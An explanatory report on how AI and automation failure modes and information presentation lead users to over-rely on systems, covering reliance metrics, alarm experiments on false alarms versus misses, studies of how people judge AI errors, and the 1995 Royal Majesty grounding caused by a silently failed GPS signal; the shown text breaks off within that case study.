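# How an AI system's failure modes and its way of presenting information lead users to over-rely on it

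## What over-reliance is and how it is measured

Over-reliance on an AI system means accepting its output when that output is wrong, or leaving it a task that a person should have kept. For example, suppose a pharmacist uses software that proposes a dose for every prescription. It proposes 50 milligrams for a patient with kidney disease, who should get half that. The patient's chart, one click away, lists the disease, but the pharmacist has seen several hundred sensible proposals from the software and dispenses the 50 milligrams without checking the chart.

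Over-reliance is a behaviour, which distinguishes it from trust. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats trust as a state of mind that makes relying more likely. Someone short of time may rely on a system without trusting it much. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a system's output over other available evidence, and it produces over-reliance. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes two kinds of error that follow from this bias. An error of commission is acting on a wrong recommendation, as the pharmacist did. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no warning. Suppose the same software shows a red banner when two drugs interact dangerously, but one day it loses its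 connection to the interaction database and shows no banners. A pharmacist who then hands out two drugs that interact has made an error of omission.

The lost connection is a failure mode, a specific way in which a system malfunctions or underperforms. It is a silent failure because the screen looks the same as when the software works and finds nothing. Presentation is every way a system communicates its output and its own state, including displays, alarms, wording, stated confidence, explanations and the product's name. A grey line reading "interaction check unavailable" would have made the failure visible without repairing the connection.

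Kahn and colleagues sort the causes of automation bias into three groups:

- the user's own biases, experience and confidence in using the system;
- the technical system, meaning its failure modes and the way it presents information;
- the organisation around both, with its rules, procedures, oversight requirements and deployment policies.

Kahn and colleagues set aside features of the task, such as time pressure and workload, though they grant that these can make the bias better or worse. This report focuses on the technical system, but causes there overlap with causes in the user and the organisation. Kahn and colleagues use Tesla's driver assistance to illustrate causes in the user and the US Army's Patriot missile system to illustrate causes in the organisation, yet both also belong among the cases below because of how the systems failed and what they displayed. For example, a driver's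 mistaken idea of what a car can do can come from the car's warnings or the name of the feature, among other sources.

### Counting accepted errors

Suppose a user works through 100 cases with an AI system that is right in 80 of them.

| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| AI wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines over-reliance as how often people agree with an AI when it is incorrect. For example, an AI gives 80 correct outputs and 20 wrong ones, and a user accepts 76 of the correct outputs and 14 of the wrong ones. Agreement is 90%, but over-reliance is 14 out of 20, or 70%. Under-reliance, the share of correct outputs the user rejects, is 4 out of 80, or 5%. Dividing the 14 accepted errors by all 100 cases would give only 14%,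 and that figure would fall as the AI improved, even if the user kept accepting errors at the same rate.

Agreement alone is a poor measure of over-reliance. A second user might accept all 80 right outputs and 10 of the wrong ones, and a third might accept 70 right outputs and all 20 wrong ones. Both agree with the AI 90% of the time, but over-reliance is 50% for the second user and 100% for the third. If each case has only two possible answers, so that rejecting a wrong one means giving the right one, the three users finish with 82, 90 and 70 correct decisions. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme example, in which the AI is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time. Joint accuracy can then be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

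The over-reliance rate has a weakness of its own, which is that accepting an answer is not the same as being swayed by it. Some of the 14 accepted errors may be mistakes that the user would have made anyway. To find out, many experiments have people answer first, then show them the AI's answer, then let them revise. Say the first user in the table did this, and that the first answers were right in 60 of the 80 cases where the AI was right and in 10 of the 20 where it was wrong (70 correct answers unaided). The user and the AI then disagree in 30 cases. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, write out the measures that apply to such disagreements:

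switch fraction = decisions switched to the AI's answer / all initial disagreements

relative AI reliance = switches to a right AI answer / cases where the AI was right and the first answer wrong

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept / cases where the AI was wrong and the first answer right

If the user switched to the AI's answer in 16 of the 20 disagreements where it was right, and in 4 of the 10 where it was wrong, the switch fraction is 67%, relative AI reliance is 80% and relative self-reliance is 60%. Of the 14 accepted errors, 10 were mistakes the user had already made independently, and in the other four the user gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one.

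Researchers disagree on whether to count a case as over-reliance when the user's first answer, the AI's advice and the user's final answer are all wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that about half count such cases, following an older convention. Another ten or so exclude them on the grounds that nobody can infer reliance when the first answer already matches the advice, a reason also given in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025). Two experiments can therefore report quite different levels of over-reliance from identical behaviour.

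Experiments now normally record a person's first answer before showing the AI's advice; 20 of the 22 experiments in the review did so. But people who have just given an answer may treat advice differently from people who see it straight away, as they do in most workplaces. Caution is also needed because 20 of the 22 experiments used laypeople or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI.

All these measures also require an answer that is either right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a conversation with a language model often has no single moment of decision, and that a reply can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next. For open-ended writing, *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) measured how closely the texts of 47 participants resembled the AI's suggestions. This measures the AI's influence but not over-reliance in the sense used here, because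 the suggestions contained no deliberate errors for participants to accept.

### When accepting every error is the best policy

There is an objection to the whole practice of counting accepted errors. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and the user alone 70% of the time, and suppose nothing in the cases lets the user tell the AI's errors from its right answers. If the user follows the AI in a share r of the cases, chosen blindly, expected accuracy is

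0.9 × r + 0.7 × (1 − r)

and this is highest when r is 1. Always accepting gives 90%. It also means accepting every single AI error, which is 100% over-reliance. A user who follows the AI in half the cases will look better on that measure and get twice as many decisions wrong.

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) distinguish two ways of grading reliance. Outcome-graded reliance depends on whether the AI turned out to be right. Strategy-graded reliance depends on whether the person had reason to expect the AI to do better than they would themselves. To show the problem with outcome grading, Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications with identical recorded details and the same AI prediction. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Under outcome grading, following the AI is appropriate for one application and inappropriate for the other, although no one could have told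 them apart.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures over-reliance in cases where the person and the AI disagree. It compares how often the person follows the AI with how often an ideally rational decision-maker would, given the same information. A person who follows the AI more often than that is over-relying on it. The framework divides the person's shortfall against the ideal into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

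Whether the user with the 30 disagreements over-relied on the AI depends on the definition. That user followed the AI in 20 of them and made 82 correct decisions. If the cases hold enough information to spot every AI error, an ideal decision-maker would also follow the AI in 20 disagreements, the 20 where it was right, and would make 90 correct decisions. The user's rate of reliance is therefore exactly right, so by this definition there is no over-reliance, even though the user accepted 70% of the AI's errors. The loss of 8 correct decisions is entirely discrimination loss.

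Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The participants followed the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The comparison somewhat favours the ideal decision-maker, because Guo and colleagues fitted it to the same data they used to score it, though they report that a coarser version led to the same conclusions.

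The objection seems right but incomplete. Accepted errors are easy to count, but over-reliance is a fault only where the user could have detected the error. The pharmacist who gave the wrong dose could have, since the chart was one click away. When the banner was missing, nothing on the screen distinguished "no interaction found" from "no check made", so it would be wrong to blame the pharmacist. Whether a user can detect an error depends largely on how the system fails and what it shows when it does.

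The 90-to-70 comparison does lean on one assumption that often fails in practice, which is that all errors cost the same. Where a few of the AI's errors are catastrophic, a policy that maximises the number of right answers may be a bad policy. (The framework of Guo and colleagues can handle this, because it scores decisions by their payoff.)

### When checking pays

Telling the difference usually takes some effort, so it helps to ask when the effort is worth it. A simple model, and a simplification, is that checking an output pays when

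p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, given what the system shows; d is the chance that a check catches the error if there is one; L is the loss that catching it avoids; and c is the cost of the check. If 2% of the proposed doses are wrong, a look at the chart catches 80% of the errors, a caught error saves 500 euros and a look costs 3 euros of working time, then the left side comes to 8 euros and the pharmacist should look. If the software's manner leads the pharmacist to believe that only 0.5% of the doses are wrong, the left side seems to be 2 euros, and not looking seems sensible. With the true value of p the formula gives what the user ought to do, and with the believed value it gives what a reasonable user will do. A system can cause over-reliance by opening a gap between the two.

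The model treats a check as all or nothing. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) is more realistic: a light check finds the obvious errors, while a deeper one takes more effort and means recomputing the result or asking an expert. It also includes the effort of redoing the task after an error is found, which must be subtracted from L in the model here. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models how long people spend on checks. In that model, a lower believed error rate always means less checking, but stopping altogether is right only below a certain true error rate. Underestimating the error rate causes a greater loss than overestimating it by the same factor. If the true rate is m times the believed one, the loss is m − 1 − ln m in the model's units, which is about 0.31 when the believed rate is half the true rate and about 0.19 when it is double.

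Vasconcelos and colleagues tested a similar weighing of costs and benefits in five experiments with 731 participants, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Over-reliance fell when a correct answer earned more money and when the AI's explanation was easier to check. This supports the idea that people ration their effort, at least in mazes and for small sums. The cost-benefit model can explain why someone doesn't check the AI's answer, but it does little to explain the severe cases that Kahn and colleagues include under automation bias, in which users have the contradictory evidence in front of them and still side with the system.

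Failure modes and presentation act on different parts of the formula:

| Term | What a failure mode changes | What presentation changes |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance of error given what is shown | How often the output is wrong, and whether wrong outputs come with any sign of trouble | Whether that sign reaches the user, and how likely an error seems |
| d, chance that a check catches it | Whether the evidence for the check suffers from the same fault | Whether the user can see independent evidence at all |
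| L, loss avoided | How much harm the error does, and how quickly | How much time remains when the user learns of it |
| c, cost of checking | Usually little, unless the failure also removes the data for a check | How many steps lie between the output and the evidence |

Whether errors are random or systematic matters mostly for p. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can go wrong in snow. Experienced photographers know this and override the automatic setting there. Random errors have no such pattern to learn. But a systematic error is only easier to catch for users who know the pattern, and a newcomer with the same camera may take badly exposed pictures all day.

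A system can help users by presenting well-calibrated confidence levels. Calibration is the match between confidence, stated or perceived, and how often the output is right. If a system is right in 90% of the cases where it states 90% confidence, the user can treat that figure as the probability that the answer is right. A system can also abstain, or decline to answer instead of guessing, so that the user sees a missing answer rather than a likely error. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that buyers should ask vendors whether the system can detect its own errors and whether someone can trace its citations, because these determine how much work review takes and most pilot projects report only accuracy.

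### Hits, misses and what a silence is worth

Alarms need their own vocabulary because an alarm system has two outputs, an alarm and silence. When there is a problem, an alarm is a hit and silence is a miss. When there is no problem, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is a correct silence. Compliance means acting as if there is a problem when the system gives an alarm. Reliance on silence, which the alarm literature calls simply "reliance", means acting as if there is no problem when the system is silent. Too much compliance leads to errors of commission, and too much reliance on silence leads to errors of omission.

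How far each output deserves belief depends on its predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are true or the share of silences that are justified:

positive predictive value = hits / (hits + false alarms)

negative predictive value = correct silences / (correct silences + misses)

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 prescriptions, 20 have a dangerous interaction. The software catches 18 of these and misses 2, and it raises 98 false alarms among the 980 harmless prescriptions. Its positive predictive value is 18 out of 116, about 16%, and its negative predictive value is 882 out of 884, or 99.8%. In the formula above, p is therefore 84% when there is an alarm and 0.2% when there is none, so the pharmacist has good reason to question an alarm and very little reason to question its absence. Both predictive values depend on how common dangerous interactions are, as well as on the software.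 If 200 of the 1,000 prescriptions were dangerous and the software had the same detection and false-alarm rates, the positive predictive value would rise to 69% and the negative predictive value would fall to 97%.

If the software loses its connection to the database, it raises no alarm for any of the 1,000 prescriptions and misses all 20 dangerous ones instead of 2. The absence of an alarm is still correct for the other 980, so the negative predictive value falls only from 99.8% to 98%, and a user who judges by experience will hardly notice. The sudden absence of false alarms might reveal the failure, but a better alarm would remove that clue too. If the software never raised false alarms, a run of 40 prescriptions without an alarm would occur about half the time even when it was working properly.

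## Warning systems that miss faults or raise false alarms: laboratory experiments

Every alarm has a threshold, the strength of evidence at which it goes off. A smoke detector with a low threshold goes off for burnt toast as well as for fires. A higher threshold stops the alarms for toast, but the detector may then miss a smouldering cable. Whoever sets the threshold chooses whether users will get more false alarms or more misses. Psychologists have run many experiments on how each error changes users' behaviour.

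Much of this work tests a prediction by Joachim Meyer, who proposed the distinction between compliance and reliance on silence. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) puts the prediction in terms of predictive values. Compliance should depend only on the share of alarms that are true, and reliance on silence only on the share of silences that are justified. If so, people whose system often gives false alarms should respond to alarms slowly or sometimes ignore them, but still feel free to attend to other things while it is silent. People whose system misses faults should keep watching for them during the silences, but respond at once when it raises an alarm.

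### Thirty-two false alarms against thirty-two misses

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students at the University of Illinois, who did two tasks at once. At the top of the screen, they used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target. At the bottom, they monitored a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. A bar showed thousands, a needle showed hundreds, and two numbers gave the safe value and the permitted deviation, for example 5,500 plus or minus 800. Participants had to work out the reading and press a key if it was outside the safe range.

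Each trial lasted 30 seconds, and half of the trials contained a fault, which began 5 to 12 seconds in. At the end of every trial the screen flashed green or red to show whether the participant had judged the gauge correctly. One group worked without help. The other three had an aid, a synthetic voice that spoke when the system registered a fault. After 20 practice trials came the 80 that counted:

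| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Justified silences | – | 40 | 8 | 40 |
| Misses | – | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Participants' detection score (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Mean response time to faults | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |

The two imperfect aids were each right in 48 of 80 trials (60%). The false-alarm aid raised 72 alarms, of which 40 (56%) were true, and was right all 8 times it stayed silent. The miss-prone aid raised 8 alarms, all of them true, and was right in 40 of the 72 trials in which it stayed silent.

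The detection score d′ ("d-prime") measures how well people tell faults from normal readings, separately from how readily they report a fault. The formula is

d′ = z(share of faults reported) − z(share of fault-free trials reported as faults)

where z turns a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve: 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and −1.28 for 10%. Someone who reports a fault equally often whether or not there is one scores 0. Someone who reports 90% of the faults and wrongly reports 10% of the normal trials scores 2.56. From the response rates that Dixon and colleagues give, the false-alarm group reported 93% of the faults and about 30% of the fault-free trials, which works out at 1.48 + 0.54, or about 2.0. The miss group reported 96% of the faults and 18% of the fault-free trials, which gives about 2.7. Both are close to the averages of the individual scores in the table.

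The group whose aid signaled every fault did worse than the group with no aid. The miss group's score did not differ reliably from the score without an aid, although its aid missed 32 of the 40 faults.

The false-alarm group agreed with 35% of the false alarms, about 11 of the 32, while the miss group agreed with only 5% of the misses, one or two of the 32. Some of the 11 errors of commission may have been misreadings of the gauge, which people also make without an aid. But people without an aid scored 3.03 on average, which corresponds to wrongly reporting a fault on only 6% or 7% of fault-free trials if they miss faults and report false ones at equal rates. The alarm therefore probably accounts for most of the 11 errors.

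Misses did not reduce compliance, as Meyer's model predicts. When the miss-prone aid gave an alarm, its users responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as users of the perfect aid (0.41 seconds). Users of the false-alarm aid took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm. Dixon and colleagues infer that these users were checking the gauge before they responded. If so, they checked poorly, because they still accepted many false alarms.

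The other half of the prediction failed. To see how far people relied on silence, Dixon and colleagues measured tracking error only in the seconds before a fault or an alarm. Users of the false-alarm aid had no reason to look at the gauge in those seconds, because the aid never missed a fault. Yet their mean tracking error was 243, compared with 182 in the miss group, though the difference was not statistically significant. Dixon and colleagues report errors of 131 with the perfect aid and 98 without an aid, but in the same sentence they write that the perfect aid may have improved tracking, so they probably swapped the two figures. Either way, the false-alarm group tracked worse than both of these groups. In trials with neither a fault nor an alarm, it still tracked significantly worse than the group with the perfect aid.

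An earlier experiment, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), tracked the eyes of student pilots as they flew a simulated drone, searched the ground for targets and monitored gauges for system failures. During quiet stretches, pilots with no aid spent 13% of their time looking at the gauges, and pilots with a perfect aid spent about 6%. The figure was 19% with an aid prone to misses and 11% with one prone to false alarms, so false alarms eliminated most of the reduction in gauge-watching that the aid was supposed to provide.

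False alarms also slowed pilots' responses to alarms. When an alarm sounded while a pilot was inspecting a target, the pilot first looked at the gauges after about 4 seconds with the miss-prone aid and 16 seconds with the aid prone to false alarms. During these inspections, pilots caught 42% of the failures with the false-alarm-prone aid, 58% with the miss-prone aid and 92% with no aid. These percentages are based on few events, because each pilot encountered only ten failures in total.

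### Why false alarms undermine trust in silence

Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations. One is that the alerts interrupted users, since the voice spoke in 72 trials for the false-alarm group and only 8 for the miss group. Another is that users notice false alarms more than misses, because a look at the gauge exposes a false alarm at once, while a miss can go unnoticed. Users may then conclude that the aid is generally bad, without tracking which kind of output is unreliable.

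The experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues is evidence against the simplest version of the second explanation. Sixty students had two seconds to search a blurred grid of nine digits for a 3, which stood for a threat. Before each grid they saw a red cue ("threat") or a green one ("no threat"), so the all-clear was as visible as the alarm, and after each answer they learned whether they had been right. The researchers compared each person's readiness to report a threat after each type of cue with their readiness in trials without cues. Making the green cues 75% accurate instead of 95% did not change how people responded to red ones. Making the red cues less accurate by the same amount eliminated reliance on the green ones, although 90% of the green cues were right in both groups.

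Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of causing a miss than a false alarm, so any doubt about the system, whatever its source, would make them stop trusting the all-clear. That seems plausible, though the experiment did not test it. In the groups with the most accurate cues, this distrust did reduce accuracy. Blindly following the cues would have given a d′ of 3.03, but participants scored 2.05 in the first block with cues and 2.39 in the second. Like the user in the previous section who follows a 90% accurate AI in only half the cases, they relied too little on the system.

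False alarms do not always do more harm than misses. In Wickens and Colcombe (2007), *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, student pilots did a tracking task while an alert warned them of approaching aircraft. For one group of twelve, the alert made 10 false alarms and 10 misses in 80 encounters. For another twelve, an alert with a lower threshold made 16 false alarms and 4 misses. The second group detected conflicts far better (d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89) and tracked slightly better. Wickens and Colcombe say they cannot fully explain so large a gain, and the two groups came from separate experiments. About 70% of the second group's alarms were true, compared with 56% in Dixon and colleagues' experiment. A moderate number of false alarms may be acceptable in exchange for fewer misses, but Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending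 their result to systems in which most alarms are false.

They also varied how the alert was presented. Pilots with the first alert detected conflicts better when a voice announced them than when the border of the display changed colour (2.14 compared with 1.37). With the second alert, which went off more often, the voice had almost no advantage and seemed to disrupt the tracking task slightly. In one of their two sessions, all the pilots had an alert with a third level for borderline cases, signalled by an amber light or the words "traffic traffic". The third level brought no general benefit, although it seems a good way to show users how far to trust an alarm. With the first alert it even made tracking worse, perhaps because busy pilots have little attention left to work out how to respond to an uncertain warning.

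How people respond to alarms also depends on how much they lose by stopping to check. Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton (2014), in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, had 60 students steer a simulated mining drill, which earned 3 minerals a second, while a tone signalled when to look in a hidden window for a full cart, worth 100. The four versions of the tone were equally good at distinguishing full carts from others but had different thresholds, from 67% hits with 3% false alarms to 91% hits with 15% false alarms. Students responded to about 97% of the tones whichever version they had, and the number of times they looked without a tone did not differ significantly either. This fits the checking formula in the previous section. If a look takes two seconds, the student gives up 6 minerals, so looking is worthwhile whenever the chance of finding a full cart is above 6%. Zuniga and colleagues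 also attribute the result to how little students lost by switching windows, and they note that nobody told the students when the tone had missed a cart.

### How far the results carry over

Participants in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues had advantages that users of real alarms rarely have. They knew from the start whether their aid would produce false alarms or misses, and they got feedback every 30 seconds. Half the trials contained a fault, so in the miss group, the aid had missed a fault nearly half the times it stayed silent. These conditions gave participants good reason to watch the gauge, so the finding that they accepted only 5% of the misses is weak evidence of how people would respond to an alarm that misses a fault once a year.

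The aids were also unusually poor, at 60% reliability. Wickens and colleagues estimate that such an aid stops being useful below about 70%. Each group had only about eight people, so the comparison between false alarms and misses is better supported than any of the percentages.

When faults are rarer, a larger share of alarms are false. The false-alarm aid in the experiment announced every fault but also went off in 80% of the fault-free trials, so 56% of its alarms were true. Suppose the same aid made 10,000 checks, with 100 real faults and 9,900 normal readings. It would produce 100 true alarms and 7,920 false ones, and only 1.2% of its alarms would be true.

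Even an aid that catches 99% of faults and goes off for only 1% of normal readings gives many false alarms when faults are rare. In 10,000 readings that include 100 faults, it gives 99 true alarms and 99 false ones, so each alarm has only a 50% chance of being true. In a laboratory where half the trials contain a fault, 99% of its alarms would be true. Wickens and Colcombe mention that in some air traffic control systems that warn of conflicts between aircraft, well over half of the alarms may be false.

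The designer can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms. With the same d′ (4.65), cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% lowers the share of faults the aid catches from 99% to about 94%. In 10,000 cases with 100 faults, the aid then gives about 94 true alarms and 10 false ones, so users can believe about nine alarms in ten. It also misses 6 faults instead of 1, but users will hardly notice these misses because they are spread over nearly 9,900 cases in which the aid gives no alarm.

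That leaves one miss in about 1,650 silences. If a look always finds the fault, then by the checking formula, checking during a silence is worthwhile only if catching a fault is worth more than the effort of 1,650 looks. In the experiment's miss group, 32 of 72 silences were misses, so catching a fault had to be worth only a little more than two looks. People who watched the gauge closely in the laboratory could therefore reasonably ignore it at work.

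Experience will not correct them either. About three in four users will not encounter a single missed fault in the first 500 times this aid stays silent. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had participants supervise a simulated process with an aid for identifying faults, and varied how long they worked with it before it failed. Failures affected trust and complacency more strongly than correct recommendations did. A user who has never seen the aid fail therefore lacks the kind of experience that changes behaviour most.

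### Errors that people would not have made themselves

Users may judge errors of the same kind differently depending on how hard the task looks. If a detector misses a person standing in plain view, users may wonder what else it misses, while an error on a blurred image may seem forgivable. The idea goes back to experiments by Madhavan and colleagues in 2006. According to *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025), these experiments showed that people distrust a detector and underestimate its reliability when it fails on images that they themselves find easy.

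If this is right, a system that fails only on difficult cases would keep its users' trust. That could lead them to over-rely on it in those cases, where they are least able to catch the error.

Müller asked people to assess a simulated AI that was supposed to detect everyone near a railway track. In each of three experiments, 33 participants saw sequences of ten images, with red highlights on the people the AI had supposedly found, and then rated its work from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, the average rating was 95.0 when the AI found everyone, 66.2 when it missed people who were hard to see, and 53.9 when it missed people in plain view. Obvious misses lowered ratings more, as the 2006 experiments would suggest, but missing anyone at all accounted for most of the drop. Even missing people who were barely visible brought the rating down to about 70.

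Where the missed person stood affected ratings more than how visible they were. When the AI missed people who were hard to see, its average rating was 36.3 if they were on the track right in front of the train and 81.9 if they were far away and off the track. Participants rated the AI lower for the possible consequences of an error, even though Müller had told them that it could not judge danger and only had to detect people.

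In the second experiment, false alarms, such as a highlight on a safety vest, got a milder rating (78.8) than misses of people who were hard to see (65.3). The ratings for the two errors no longer differed significantly when the object or person was off the track and at least 40 metres away. The milder rating for false alarms seems to contradict what Dixon and colleagues found, but the two experiments measured different things. Müller's participants saw the original image next to the highlighted one and had no second task, so a false alarm took up none of their time or attention. They may also have been thinking of the consequences on a railway, where a false alarm delays a train and a miss can kill someone. People's opinion of an error is therefore a poor guide to how it will affect their work.

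Ratings also don't show whether people would keep using the system. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) used money to measure this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They studied the "jagged frontier" of generative AI, its tendency to fail at things people find easy while succeeding at things people find hard. In the experiment, 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool got one, three or five of them wrong, with the errors on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones.

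Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned 50 cents. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Participants did best by bidding exactly what the chance was worth to them, because their bid determined whether they bought it but didn't affect the price.

More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the errors fell on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference (23 cents compared with 25), but Anthis and colleagues had designed the experiment to detect differences of about 5 cents, so it can't rule out a smaller effect. Errors on easy diagrams did, however, lower participants' expectations of AI more than errors on hard ones, as measured by questionnaires before and after the task. Among people who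 rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who had seen five easy errors also bid clearly less than those who had seen five hard ones, though this analysis was exploratory and needs replication.

The bids varied little with the error rate. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding as often as it had in the demonstration, and who cared only about average winnings, would bid 45 cents after one error, 35 after three and 25 after five. Those bids span 20 cents, while the actual bids spanned only 6. Participants had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves, so the low bids may partly reflect effort and doubts about their own skill. But if people adjust this little to errors they have just watched and counted, they will probably adjust even less to errors they have to find themselves.

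Anthis and colleagues suggest that reliance depends on how clearly users can see what a tool can do, whether or not its pattern of errors resembles a human one. People use a calculator without hesitation, for example, because they know what to expect from it, even though it is nothing like a person. Both error patterns in the experiment were easy to spot, since participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty and then got a summary of the results. Anthis and colleagues propose hiding the pattern next, for example by tying the errors to unusual characters in the labels or scattering them at random. They expect this to reduce reliance more than errors on easy diagrams did. That seems likely as long as users can still tell when the tool is wrong, as they could for every diagram in this experiment's demonstration.

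## A position display that hid a lost satellite signal: the Royal Majesty, 1995

The officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty sailed for about 33 hours without learning that their ship had lost its satellite signal, whereas participants in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues learned every 30 seconds whether they had missed a fault. On the evening of 10 June 1995, the ship ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, about 17 nautical miles (31 kilometres) from where the officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board were injured, but repairs and lost revenue cost about 7 million dollars. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), lists the officers' "overreliance" on the ship's automation first among the causes.

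### How the failure stayed silent

The ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June. Its autopilot, made by the German company STN Atlas, steered along a programmed route and corrected for wind and current. It relied on a GPS receiver made by Raytheon for the ship's position. A radar screen at the central console showed the ship, its route and the buoys along the route on an electronic map.

The cable to the GPS antenna ran unprotected across the bridge roof, where people sometimes walked. About 52 minutes after departure, its connection at the antenna came loose. The signal returned briefly, then disappeared for good at about 13:11. The NTSB could not establish whether someone had tripped over the cable or damaged it during maintenance.

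The receiver then switched automatically to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, its speed and its compass heading. If a ship heads north at 20 knots (20 nautical miles an hour) for half an hour, dead reckoning puts it 10 miles north of where it started. If a current has also carried it a quarter of a mile west, the estimate is off by that distance, and every later estimate includes that error. Raytheon had designed the receiver in the 1980s, before the GPS satellite network was complete, and included dead reckoning to cover the gaps in satellite coverage.

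The receiver labelled its data as GPS data whether they came from satellites or from dead reckoning. It changed a status flag from "valid" to "invalid", but STN Atlas had not programmed the autopilot to read that flag. The company's designers expected a GPS receiver without a signal to send blanks, stop sending or repeat its last position, all of which the autopilot could detect. The industry's data standard had no agreed way to indicate that a position came from dead reckoning, so each manufacturer made its own assumptions.

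As another safeguard, the autopilot did its own dead reckoning and would sound a loud alarm if the result differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. But both devices now used the same compass and the same speed measurement, so their estimates stayed almost identical as they went wrong, and the alarm never sounded.

Without dead reckoning as a fallback, the crew would probably have learned of the failure within a minute. In tests after the accident, the receiver's position froze when it got neither satellite signals nor speed and heading. At its average speed of about 19 knots, the ship would have moved 200 metres from a frozen position in about 20 seconds, which was enough to trigger the alarm. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995), an urgent letter to shipping organisations, the receiver that the cruise line installed after the accident cannot do dead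 reckoning. When it loses the signal, it blanks its position, which should set off the alarm immediately.

### What the officers could see and hear

The receiver gave three indications of the change:

- a series of chirps, like a wristwatch alarm, lasting about one second in total;
- the letters "DR" (dead reckoning) and "SOL" (meaning that it had no satellite solution for the position), which stayed on its small screen for the rest of the voyage;
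- an electrical signal for an external alarm, which the installer had never connected.

The receiver was on a chart table about 15 feet (4.6 metres) behind the console, on the other side of a wall. An officer at the console was unlikely to hear the chirps or see the letters, and nothing changed on the console. The electronic map still showed the ship on its route.

The officers went to the receiver every hour to copy its position onto a paper chart. They all testified that they knew what the letters meant but had not seen them during their watches. *On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002) describes the letters as about one-sixth the size of the position figures, and distinguishes between data that are available and data that people can actually observe while they work. The officers came for a position, and the figures looked the same as before even though the receiver now calculated them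 differently, which changed what they meant. A similar problem can arise in driver assistance when a camera loses sight of the road.

Experience had also taught the officers to watch for a different sign of GPS trouble. In earlier months, interference or obstructions had sometimes disturbed the signal for a few minutes, which made the position jump and the map jerk around the screen, and usually set off the autopilot's alarm. The crew called this "chopping". The cruise line moved the antenna in February 1995 to reduce it, and complaints fell. As far as the officers could tell, GPS was almost always working when the alarm was silent, so they had reason to conclude that a steady map and a silent alarm meant the signal was fine.

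### A drift of half a knot

From the first loss of signal at 12:52 on 9 June to the grounding at 22:25 on 10 June, 33 hours and 33 minutes passed. The average drift was therefore

17 nautical miles / 33.55 hours ≈ 0.51 knots

or about 26 centimetres per second. The wind blew from the east-northeast, almost at right angles to the ship's course. By the NTSB's estimate, it could have produced a current of 0.32 knots, which would account for about 11 of the 17 miles. The wind also pushed directly against the ship's tall sides.

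At 19 knots, a sideways drift of half a knot turns a ship's path by only about one and a half degrees, which is within the one to three degrees by which the Royal Majesty's heading already varied. The error grew by about two miles during a four-hour watch, which did no harm in the open ocean and produced no visible sign. The chart passed to the next officer showed the ship exactly on course. A sudden jump of two miles would have set off the alarm, but the gradual error did not.

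### Evidence from outside the system

The crew had several ways to find out where the ship was without GPS, most of them useful only near the coast.

| Evidence | What it could have revealed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Loran-C, a navigation system using radio stations on land | The ship's true position | Officers plotted only GPS positions |
| Depth sounder | Shallow water, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding | The alarm was still on its harbour setting of 0 metres instead of the usual 3 |
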